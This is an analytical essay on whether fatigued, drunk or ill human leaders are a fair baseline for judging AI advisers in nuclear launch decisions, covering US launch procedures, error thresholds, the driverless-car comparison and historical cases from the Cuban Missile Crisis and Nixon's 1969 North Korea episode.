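# Human leaders' record of error as the baseline for judging AI nuclear advisers

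## Nuclear decisions, AI advisers and what a baseline is

In nuclear-armed states, a handful of people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president alone decides. As AI systems have improved, some strategists have proposed using them as advisers that would interpret events or recommend options in a crisis, while a human would still decide. Such an adviser would usually be a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and reason in words. Critics reply that these systems make mistakes, and that one mistake could kill millions. People also make mistakes, and some analysts argue that it is only fair to compare the adviser with the leaders who actually decide, some of whom have been tired, drunk, ill or frightened.

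To judge that argument, readers need to know something about how a president decides to order a strike, where AI might enter the process, and what would count as an error by the president or the AI.

### From warning to order

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of US launch authority, borrows political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between cases where the military wakes up the president and cases where the president wakes up the military. The United States built its procedures around a surprise attack, in which the military would wake up the president.

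Satellites are the first to detect a launch, because their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a large rocket almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the Pentagon, to the US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado, and to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces. Ground radars can pick up long-range missiles in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the military calls this double check "dual phenomenology". The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false infrared reading will probably not cause a false radar reading as well.

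Warning teams then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Duty officers start a conference call and bring in more senior people, and the president joins if the threat still looks real. In a massive surprise attack the officers would skip most of those steps, so the president could be on the line within minutes of the launch and could order a response before the radars had confirmed anything.

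On the call, the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on strike options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would add their views if asked. Any of them might be unreachable. The options come from a "black book" of plans that military staff and lawyers prepared long before. A former aide to President Clinton likened its format to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners can put together a small new strike during a crisis, but not a large one. Once the president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code, the Pentagon sends the launch crews a message of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive it, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

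Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order, according to the Congressional Research Service, though doubts about its legality would probably lead to consultation and changes to the order. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines close to the coast would take perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after allowing time for detection, conferencing and launch, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

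That ten-minute limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. He can also wait, since submarines at sea and bombers already in the air might survive. There is no such deadline when the president calls the military first. Officers at the command center would have time to ask why he is calling, bring in his advisers and, if the order is illegal, refuse it. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that such a conversation would most likely start during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear adversary. An adviser might then have days to help.

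Britain arranges the same decision differently. It carries its own nuclear warheads only on submarines and keeps one submarine at sea at all times. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can still give orders during a crisis, but Britain does not have to fire within minutes to keep its ability to fire, and its leader decides in advance what should happen in the worst case.

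### Three roles for AI

AI could detect attacks, advise the person who decides, or do the deciding.

Detection is the least novel use of AI in nuclear decisions. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US warning systems are already partly automated. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi distinguishes detection from advice because a system may be good at recognizing a launch and still lack the political and military context to tell whether the launch is a threat.

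Advice begins with that second judgment. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, gives an example in which the United States is at war with China and considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model built on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims and their forces might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would weigh these estimates alongside other information. The figures are invented, and Peters does not explain how to check them.

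*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, says that no serious proposal exists to give a computer the launch decision. It also describes a harder case, in which a fully automated chain turns raw satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, but has only the information the machine supplied and so cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The line between advising and deciding therefore depends on what other information the leader has.

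AI advice could also reach the president without an AI system being used on the conference call. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries that an intelligence analyst far from the nuclear chain could use a language model and its output could go into a broader assessment. That assessment could then reach the people preparing nuclear options with no label showing that AI contributed, and the president would be taking advice from an AI system without knowing it.

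### What governments have promised, and what they have built

Official commitments protect the decision much better than the advice behind it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and advice, but the pledge requires a human to be involved without excluding AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also notes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or drafting recommendations.

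Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in November 2024, stressing the need for human rather than AI control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and does not cover the use of AI for detection or advice.

In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". That principle covers what happens after the president decides. Congress was mostly encouraging about AI's use before that point and saw opportunities for it to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, provided that it did not expose the weapons to new risks.

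In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft defense act for fiscal 2027, which would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to write strong limits into the act.

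It is hard to establish how far AI had entered nuclear systems by late 2026, because states do not publish this information. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but thought it would almost certainly enter neighboring systems. Six months later the head of Strategic Command described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission, in a passage quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The rest of the passage, though, is about analyzing and interpreting vast streams of data, which is some way from advising a president. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) thought that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for conventional planning, intelligence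 and office work, with some progress in protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack. By September 2026 Isabelle Williams wrote, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, that AI was already moving into uses across the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support.

These four accounts are mostly consistent. AI was used earlier in the process, on the material from which people make nuclear assessments, and none of the accounts puts an AI adviser on the president's call.

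### Two kinds of error

A false alarm error means treating a harmless event as an attack, or escalating without cause. A missed warning error means treating a real attack or threat as harmless. Anyone who judges warnings can make both errors, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

In an invented example, satellites detect two rockets rising from the ocean. An AI adviser uses the sensor data, intelligence reports and the state of relations with the likely adversary to estimate the chance of a real attack at 70 percent. If its operators have set it to recommend treating an event as an attack whenever the chance exceeds 60 percent, it will do so here, which is a false alarm error if the rockets carry weather instruments. With the same sensors, evidence and reasoning but a threshold of 80 percent, it would recommend waiting, which is a missed warning error if the rockets carry warheads.

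Now imagine 1,000 such warnings, 100 of them real, which is vastly more than any state will ever see:

| Adviser's estimate of an attack | Real attacks | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80 percent | 80 | 5 |
| 60 to 80 percent | 14 | 6 |
| Below 60 percent | 6 | 889 |

With the threshold at 60 percent, the adviser makes 11 false alarm errors and 6 missed warning errors. Raising the threshold to 80 percent cuts false alarm errors to 5 but increases missed warning errors to 20. To reduce both at once, the adviser needs better evidence or must use its existing evidence better.

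The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a false alarm error causes harm F, a missed warning error causes harm M, and the attack is real with probability p, then treating the event as an attack has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and treating it as harmless has an expected harm of p × M. The first is smaller only when p is greater than F / (F + M). The threshold is therefore 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and 90 percent if starting a nuclear war by mistake is nine times as bad as responding late to a real attack.

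M depends on a country's forces. A state with missiles in silos may lose them if it waits, while a state whose weapons are hidden at sea loses much less by waiting, so the same adviser with the same evidence ought to be slower to recommend a response in London than in Washington. A single error rate is also a poor measure of an adviser or a president, because a machine that always recommended waiting would never make a false alarm error but would miss every real attack.

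### Candidate baselines

A baseline is the performance against which an AI adviser is judged. There are at least five possible baselines, and writers on the subject often don't state which one they are using. Peters concludes that if AI models can predict an adversary's responses better than humans can, it is "irresponsible not to use them", but doesn't specify which humans, or in what condition. Shanahan calls the standard of accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations "absolute", and a few pages later calls humans "highly fallible". No human meets an absolute standard, so the two remarks imply different baselines.

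A perfect judge would make neither kind of error, but nobody could do that with existing sensors. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in a warning.

The rested expert knows warning systems and nuclear strategy, has slept, is sober, and has time to read the evidence. Researchers could test such people against a machine on the same cases, but elected leaders are not usually experts of this kind.

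The "impaired leader alone" baseline is a head of government whose judgment is temporarily impaired by fatigue, alcohol, drugs, illness or acute stress, and who has nobody at hand to object. The case is plausible because a US president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

The leader with staff and procedures is the arrangement the United States actually has. The leader, who may be impaired, is supported by two types of sensor, a conference that expands in stages, and officers who can ask questions, although some of this protection is lost in the fastest scenario.

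The last option is the same leader with an AI adviser and the same staff and procedures. Strictly speaking, this is the arrangement being tested, but it belongs on the list because it is what a government would be choosing. Its performance depends on more than the adviser's accuracy, because the leader may dismiss good advice or may accept bad advice despite contrary evidence, which is known as automation bias.

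The choice among the five baselines can reverse the verdict on an adviser. The adviser in the table, with its threshold at 60 percent, made 11 false alarm errors and 6 missed warning errors, so it fails against the perfect judge. If an impaired leader alone would have made 40 and 15 on the same warnings, the adviser looks like a great improvement against that baseline. But if staff and procedures would bring the leader's errors down to 8 and 5, the adviser is less accurate than the system it would join. It might still help if it caught some of the 13 errors that the leader and staff let through, but it might also lead them to make new ones.

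## The argument that fairness requires comparison with real leaders

People who defend AI advisers usually choose the tired, drunk or frightened leader as their baseline, and the reason they give is fairness. The argument has five steps:

1. In a nuclear crisis, somebody has to judge what is happening and what to do about it.
2. If no AI system helps, the judgment falls to an actual person, not an ideal one.
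3. Fatigue, alcohol, drugs, illness and stress often impair actual people.
4. An adviser that errs less than those people would lower the risk of nuclear war.
5. So anyone who rejects the adviser for being imperfect, while putting up with an imperfect leader, applies a double standard.

Parts of this argument are plainly right. But most of the people who developed it were thinking about soldiers choosing targets or analysts reading intelligence, and not all of it applies to a president weighing nuclear use.

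### Where the argument comes from

Lawyers developed much of this argument while debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, examined what governments had said about such weapons in international talks. States had not agreed that a human must make each targeting decision, so Jensen concluded that the law does not currently require this. He urged states to keep developing the weapons because they promise better compliance with the laws of war. As his title suggests, a rule that requires human judgment also lets in human error, and the fairness argument rests on this point.

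Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues against critics who object to autonomous weapons systems (AWS) because they are not human. According to a critical reply, Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Heller's case rests partly on the biases and negative emotions of human soldiers.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, extended the argument from weapons to high-stakes military decisions in general. In *Meat Versus Machines*, published in War Room in 2024, they wrote that human intuition has no guaranteed advantage over AI and that the Pentagon should stop assuming it does. Their best argument draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that experts develop good intuition only where events follow regular patterns, where they can practice repeatedly,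 and where they quickly learn whether they were right. These conditions are seldom present in war, and even less so in a nuclear crisis.

They also cite another psychologist, Paul Meehl, who found that crude statistical formulas matched or beat clinicians' predictions. His finding is a reason to doubt leaders' intuition, but it gives little reason to trust a machine's advice in a nuclear crisis. Researchers could check Meehl's formulas against what later happened to the patients, whereas nobody has a set of nuclear crises for which the right decisions are known.

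Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, made a version of this argument in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation with two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire. Schneider said he would take a Waymo driverless taxi over an ordinary human driver "10 times out of 10". He said AI was not yet that good at judging what was going on inside the Kremlin, but he expected that in five or ten years AI agents would gather and interpret intelligence more thoroughly than "your sleep-deprived 25-year-old".

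### Horowitz's two lists

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) applies the point about human error to the nuclear debate. Citing Jensen, he writes, "Tired, angry, or undertrained humans make mistakes that cost lives," and adds that algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance on such people.

That sentence comes from a list of reasons why AI might not undermine strategic stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. He also lists reasons why AI might undermine it, so the sentence isn't his verdict.

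The first item on the worrying list is early warning. An algorithm for spotting launches would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. An adversary might also hack or fool it. A state that trusted the algorithm completely might remove the officers who watch for attacks, or the officers might stay but stop questioning it. AI might also help an enemy track mobile missiles and submarines, so that their owner feared losing them and felt pressure to fire first. With AI, states might be tempted to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. AI might also speed up conventional war until governments, afraid of losing before they had time to think, planned to launch on warning or gave commanders advance authority to launch.

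Several things are reassuring. Militaries test their systems and want them to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Submarines are hard to track, and a mobile launcher can move before a strike arrives. Uncrewed vehicles that stay at sea or in the air for months might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy. War plans already account for the possibility of conventional defeat. Software that recognized a launch sooner would give a leader more time, which Horowitz thinks could allow more deliberate reasoning.

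He does not take a side, because the evidence that would settle the matter doesn't exist. He theorizes that when a technology is new, people often think it works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. Later it may improve until people trust it less than they should. If he is right, a government cannot judge from an adviser's error rate alone whether the adviser lowers risk, since the risk also depends on what its users believe about it. He also expects states that are sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI.

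### Must somebody judge, and in what condition?

Hardly anyone denies that somebody has to judge, but the time limit is easier to dispute, since a government might give its leader more than ten minutes by changing its forces or its plans. Schneider himself told his guests that once a stressed president has five minutes to choose a war plan, "we're already in a terrible position". He thought AI might help most in peacetime or while tension was rising. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recommends limits on hypersonic weapons, which maneuver around sensors and could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide.

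A defender of the argument can reply that waiting is also a judgment, and the wrong one if the attack is real and the country loses its ability to respond. That is true and saves the premise, but it does not show that the person judging needs an AI system.

Bo objects to the next step, the choice between a machine and a person. Militaries mostly plan to combine the two, and a wrong strike is likely to come from a series of linked errors by sensors, software and people. She would therefore ask how well the combination performs, not whether machines are better than humans. A defender of the fairness argument can answer her by comparing a leader and staff who have an AI adviser with the same leader and staff without one, since both are real arrangements with faults. But the defender can then no longer rely only on the adviser's score when tested alone.

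The historical record includes plenty of leaders who were drunk, ill or exhausted. A president who drinks too much one night in fifty will probably be sober on the night of a surprise attack, but a long crisis itself causes fatigue and fear. According to AI Frontiers, leaders under time pressure tend to lock in on the first ideas proposed. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its frantic early days, and the United States discarded them when it had more time. Both sides of the debate can cite this example, since it shows people proposing dangerous options under stress and also rejecting them later.

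Leaders' reluctance also helps. Vaddi said people in power, in the Soviet Union and China as well as the United States, "really don't want to use nuclear weapons". A tired president who dreads nuclear war may still wait for more evidence, and a laboratory test of tired people doing a neutral task would not show the effect of that dread.

### Do fewer errors mean less risk?

An adviser who errs less than the leader may not lower the risk, because the result depends on what the leader does with the advice.

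The same adviser can increase or reduce a leader's false alarms, depending on how he uses its advice. Suppose that, out of 100 harmless events, the leader alone would mistake 10 for attacks and the adviser alone would mistake 5 others. If the leader responds whenever either of them sees an attack, he will respond to 15 harmless events, which is worse than having no adviser. If he always defers to the adviser, he will respond to 5. If he responds only when both see an attack, he will respond to none, although he will miss more real attacks.

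Hill and Gerras challenge the same step in a second essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. The US military assumes that people and machines have different strengths and so will do better together than either would alone. Hill and Gerras think that in a fast, intense war the people will become a bottleneck. They expect decision-makers who cannot keep up to approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or change the system's settings without permission. The essay quotes an officer who used Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, spent 20 seconds on each target, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human".

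A president does not have to work through thousands of targets, so the bundling problem mostly disappears. But the temptation to accept a recommendation unchecked remains, because ten minutes is also very little time.

Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons making lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI to advise while a human decides. If human error is a good reason to consult a machine but also undermines the consultation, the same reasoning seems to recommend removing the human. McGuire's practical answer, in the ChinaTalk conversation, was that removing the president would add substantial risk for very little benefit, because keeping him involved means only "a very stressful few minutes". This answer does not depend on the president judging better than a machine.

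### Political judgment

Vaddi conceded to Schneider that AI agents would probably do the young analyst's work better, but said that "nuclear weapons use is inherently a political decision". An analysis might show that a strike would destroy its targets and leave the enemy no choice but surrender, without accounting for whether the enemy's people would fight on. He allowed that AI might become good at estimating such things, but the president would still have to consider geopolitics and domestic politics together and draw on his own experience and feelings. If cold analysis were enough, the United States could have fed its war plans into a computer long ago.

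Schneider then gave an example that supported Vaddi's argument. A computer might calculate a 97 percent chance that a particular bomb would kill Iran's supreme leader, but still be unable to predict with much confidence who would replace him or whether unrest would follow.

Vaddi is right that error rates do not cover the whole decision. Whether two rockets carry warheads is a question of fact, but how much risk of a mistaken nuclear war a country should run to avoid a late response is a question of values. The threshold formula, F / (F + M), separates these questions. An AI adviser may estimate the probability of an attack better than a person. F and M, the harms from a false alarm error and a missed warning error, depend on what the leader and the country care about.

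Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a real attack at 80 percent. A leader who thinks a mistaken war would be nine times as bad as a late response should respond only if the chance is above 90 percent, so he should wait. A leader who thinks it would be only three times as bad has a threshold of 75 percent, so he should respond. They would act differently because their values differ, and neither would be wrong about the facts.

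So the objection barely applies to an adviser that supplies only the probability. It is much stronger against one that recommends an option, because any recommendation depends on some weighing of the harms, whether or not anyone chose the weights deliberately. An adviser's low error rate on the facts is no reason to let it set those weights. Defenders of AI advice can reasonably reply that impairment damages political judgment too, since a frightened or drunk president may weigh the harms as badly as he reads the evidence.

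AI Frontiers predicts that a leader consulting an AI system about a nuclear strike would be among "the most unlikely of political outcomes", because politicians are confident in their own judgment and the public distrusts AI. Only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. The prediction may well hold for the president's conference call, but it is less convincing for the assessments that analysts write beforehand, since AI can contribute to those without the president asking for it or knowing about it.

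### Responsibility

Another objection is that a machine cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. Lawyers who study autonomous weapons call this the accountability gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and if a software fault leads to unlawful killing, perhaps no human had either.

Heller also applies the fairness argument to accountability. He argues that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no crime, so human warfare already has an accountability gap, and the gap that machines create should trouble us only if it is larger. Bo agrees that a gap exists now but does not accept that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare humans with machines, because programmers, the people who label training data, and commanders all help shape what an AI-assisted force does. She wants the law to deal with the errors of that whole system.

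A president who acts on an AI's advice is still formally responsible for the order, just as he would be after bad advice from a general, so an AI adviser seems to avoid the problem. But this responsibility means less when he is less able to check the advice. A president who has heard officers disagree, and has asked one of them how she knows, has made the decision his own. If he has only a few minutes, one AI assessment and nothing to compare it to, he is responsible in roughly the way that people are responsible for contracts they signed without reading.

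After a nuclear war there might also be no court or electorate left to hold anyone to account. The practical value of responsibility is that people take more care beforehand when they expect to answer for what they say. A general who advises the president risks his career and lives in the country that the enemy would attack. An AI system has no comparable stake, but the company that built it and the officials who approved it do, and a government could make them answer for how they tested it.

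### The driverless car

The comparison with real people has worked best in driving. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020, a reduction of 82 percent.

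Those figures come from a company reporting on its own product, but outside researchers have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. The institute's president, David Harkey, also made the fairness point, noting that human drivers are sometimes impaired, sleepy or inattentive.

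The case for riding in a Waymo requires only that it crash less per mile than the people who would otherwise be driving, not that it be perfect. Making the same case for an AI nuclear adviser would require equivalents for the mile, the crash and the human driver.

Miles driven measure how many chances a driver has had to go wrong. The nearest equivalent for a leader is probably the number of warnings or crises they have had to judge. Cars cover millions of miles, and Waymo can adjust its benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives most. But warnings serious enough to reach a president are rare, and no two are much alike. Suppose leaders misjudge one such warning in 100. An AI adviser would have to judge about 300 in a row correctly before its developers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was lower. They could use simulated warnings instead, but the result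 would depend on how well the simulations matched an attack that nobody has seen.

People can see and count car crashes, though even this takes work. Of 736 crashes on public roads in which automation was driving, IIHS judged only 22 percent serious enough for an ordinary person to have reported them to the police. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes. The nuclear equivalent of a crash would be a war that started from a misjudged warning, and there has never been one. Researchers can count near misses, but they then have to decide what almost happened, often without seeing the secret records. Engineers can also study the data from a crash while other cars keep driving, whereas a nuclear adviser's first serious error might leave nobody able to study it.

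The choice of drivers for the comparison matters just as much. Waymo's benchmark covers people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, whether sober, drunk, alert or half asleep. A comparison with drunk drivers alone would have made the cars look even better but given passengers less useful information. People who compare an AI adviser with an impaired leader are doing something similar. The equivalent of Waymo's benchmark would be leaders in whatever condition they are in when warnings arrive, along with the staff who support them. Schneider's 25-year-old is an even weaker benchmark, since other people check a junior analyst's work before it reaches a president.

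The analogy also fails because a Waymo replaces the driver, while an adviser leaves the leader in charge. The adviser is more like the partial automation in many ordinary cars, which can steer and brake but needs a person to stay alert and take over. IIHS warns that such systems carry different risks, because supervising them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much, so Waymo's safety record is not evidence about them.

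A good record in one setting is also weak evidence about another. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This does not contradict the 82 percent figure, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. An adviser that did well on exercises and routine intelligence might similarly fail in its first real crisis. A president with missiles on the way could not stop and wait for engineers to look for the fault, as Waymo could.

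### A fair comparison and a sufficient one

A comparison is fair if it holds the person and the machine to the same standard. Even if the machine passes a fair comparison, a government may not have good enough reason to use it.

Suppose an exhausted leader misreads 30 percent of warnings and an AI adviser misreads 20 percent. The comparison is fair and the adviser is more accurate, but if a rested deputy would misread only 5 percent, the government would do better to have the deputy assess the warnings. A watch that tracks sleep might also help by showing the leader that he is too tired to decide.

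The fairness argument succeeds against a critic who says only that AI systems make mistakes, because leaders make mistakes too and the critic needs some further reason to treat the machine differently. But the critics above have further reasons. Bo doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors, Vaddi thinks the decision involves more than accuracy, and McGuire sees little to gain from replacing the president. Horowitz, who is not really a critic, observes that systems able to launch nuclear weapons require far more trust than ordinary weapons do.

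It is also reasonable to ask more of an AI adviser than of human leaders, because a country needs someone in charge of its weapons but does not need an AI adviser. Officials have spent decades building procedures around the failings of human leaders, and they have had much less time to learn how language models fail. A drug company has to show that patients do better with its drug, not just that they are sick. The maker of an AI adviser should likewise have to show that leaders and their staff judge better with it than without it.

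How much evidence an AI adviser needs depends on its job. Officers could test an adviser that only points out disagreements between satellite and radar data in every exercise, and a president could ignore it with little risk. An adviser that recommends a nuclear strike would need far more trust, and there are no past nuclear exchanges to test it on.

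## Leaders who were drunk, ill, medicated or exhausted

Some people were impaired while they controlled nuclear weapons, as the fairness argument assumes. But writers who cite this history often don't ask how good the evidence is that a leader was impaired when he made a particular decision, or whether the impairment made any difference. A sick leader may choose what a healthy one would have chosen, and a leader may be drunk when he has no decision to make.

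The best evidence comes from records made at the time, such as tapes, transcripts and meeting notes. Memoir writers were there, but they wrote years later and had reputations to protect. Second-hand claims, repeated by people who may not have witnessed the events, are the weakest evidence. Well-documented cases are also few, which *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023) names as one of its main limitations. The paper also warns against generalizing from the best-documented case, the Cuban Missile Crisis.

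### Kennedy and Khrushchev, October 1962

President Kennedy was much sicker than the public knew. He had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormones that help the body cope with stress, as well as colitis and chronic back pain. The historian Robert Dallek gained access to Kennedy's medical files and described them in *An Unfinished Life* (2003). During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy was taking hydrocortisone, testosterone, salt tablets, antibiotics and drugs for his bowels. Steroids can affect mood and sleep, so they may have affected his decisions.

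Kennedy also secretly taped meetings with his advisers, so historians can hear him reasoning. Dallek concluded from the tapes that the drugs did not cloud Kennedy's thinking and that he might have been unable to function without them. On October 27, the most dangerous day of the crisis, Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb any missile site that did this, but he held off. He also argued, against most of his advisers, for taking seriously a Soviet offer to trade the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey.

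Another doctor, Max Jacobson, gave Kennedy injections containing amphetamines in 1961, including around the time of the Vienna summit with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The evidence that Jacobson treated Kennedy during the missile crisis is much weaker.

During the Cuban missile crisis, both the American and Soviet governments were short of sleep. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, wrote in *Decision-Making in the White House* (1963) that he had seen fatigue numb the good sense of normally articulate men. Khrushchev recalled spending a night fully dressed on a couch in his Kremlin office. On October 26 he sent Kennedy a letter so long and emotional that people later speculated about his state of mind. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, insisted in his memoir that the letter was not incoherent. It also outlined a settlement in which the Soviet Union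 would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

The evidence of illness and exhaustion is strong, but there is little sign that either made the two leaders more reckless. Fear may even have helped, because according to Messmer and colleagues, the crisis began to ease only when each side became more worried about losing control of escalation.

### The submarine B-59

The worst physical conditions of the crisis were at sea. B-59 was one of four Soviet diesel submarines on their way to Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The submarines were built for northern waters, and their cooling failed in the Atlantic heat. Officers later described temperatures above 45 degrees Celsius (113 degrees Fahrenheit), scarce drinking water and so much carbon dioxide that men fainted. An officer on a sister submarine, B-36, recorded similar conditions in a diary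 at the time, so this part of the story is well supported.

On October 27, American destroyers found B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but the submarine crews said nobody had told them. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo.

The famous account of what happened next comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team and whose recollections appeared in Russia in 2002. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who was exhausted and could not reach Moscow, shouted that a war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the flotilla who was on board, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. The captain calmed down and brought the submarine to the surface.

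In Orlov's account, Savitsky controlled his own anger after talking to two colleagues, whereas popular versions say that Arkhipov alone refused his consent and saved the world. Other captains from the flotilla doubted that Savitsky ever gave such an order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, fired their guns and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. A captain might easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight.

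The heat and bad air were real, but the claim that Savitsky nearly fired rests mainly on one witness, Orlov, who spoke about it publicly four decades later. Even if Orlov was right, it is hard to say how much the conditions impaired Savitsky's judgment and contributed to his outburst. He had no radio contact and could hear explosions around his hull, and a rested captain with the same information might also have concluded that the war had begun. Arkhipov was breathing the same air, so if he did calm Savitsky, it was because he was a second person with independent standing, not because he was in better health.

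### Nixon and North Korea, April 1969

The best-known story about a drunk president and nuclear weapons is about Richard Nixon. On April 15, 1969, North Korean jets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. George Carver, the CIA's top Vietnam specialist, reportedly said that Nixon "became incensed and ordered a tactical nuclear strike", and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were asked to recommend targets. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then phoned the chiefs, who agreed to do nothing until Nixon sobered up in the morning.

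The Snopes fact-check *Did Richard Nixon order Nuclear Strike On North Korea While Drunk?* traces the story to a 2000 book by Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan, published six years after Carver died. Snopes found no other evidence for the story and declined to rate it true or false. It is unclear from Carver's quoted words whether he witnessed any of this or heard about it from someone else.

In KPBS's *Nixon Considered Nuclear Option Against N. Korea* (2010), the pilot Bruce Charles recalled being on alert that day at Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, with a nuclear bomb of about 330 kilotons on his plane. His colonel showed him a message with instructions to prepare to strike his target, a North Korean airstrip. Around dusk, the colonel told him the strike would probably not happen that day. Dusk in Korea was about five in the morning in Washington, so the timing is compatible with officials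 waiting for Nixon to sober up.

But nobody has confirmed Charles's story, and an alert does not require a presidential order to attack. *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010) describes a Pentagon plan from the same day for conventional air strikes, which proposed keeping nuclear forces in the western Pacific on alert in case North Korea hit back. Commanders may only have been taking precautions.

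The other documents that Wampler collected also make a nuclear order look less likely. The United States had no detailed plans for retaliation when the plane went down. A paper for Nixon's meeting with his advisers on April 16 listed options from shelling the coast to mining North Korean waters, all of them explicitly non-nuclear. The Pentagon developed FREEDOM DROP, its plan for limited nuclear strikes, later, to prepare for the next provocation. Morton Halperin, then on the National Security Council staff, told the makers of the KPBS report that he knew of no nuclear strike under consideration, but that Nixon had decided to bomb a North Korean air base with conventional weapons. Nixon called off the bombing after members of Congress praised him for restraint before he had decided on it. Kissinger later called the response "weak, indecisive and disorganized".

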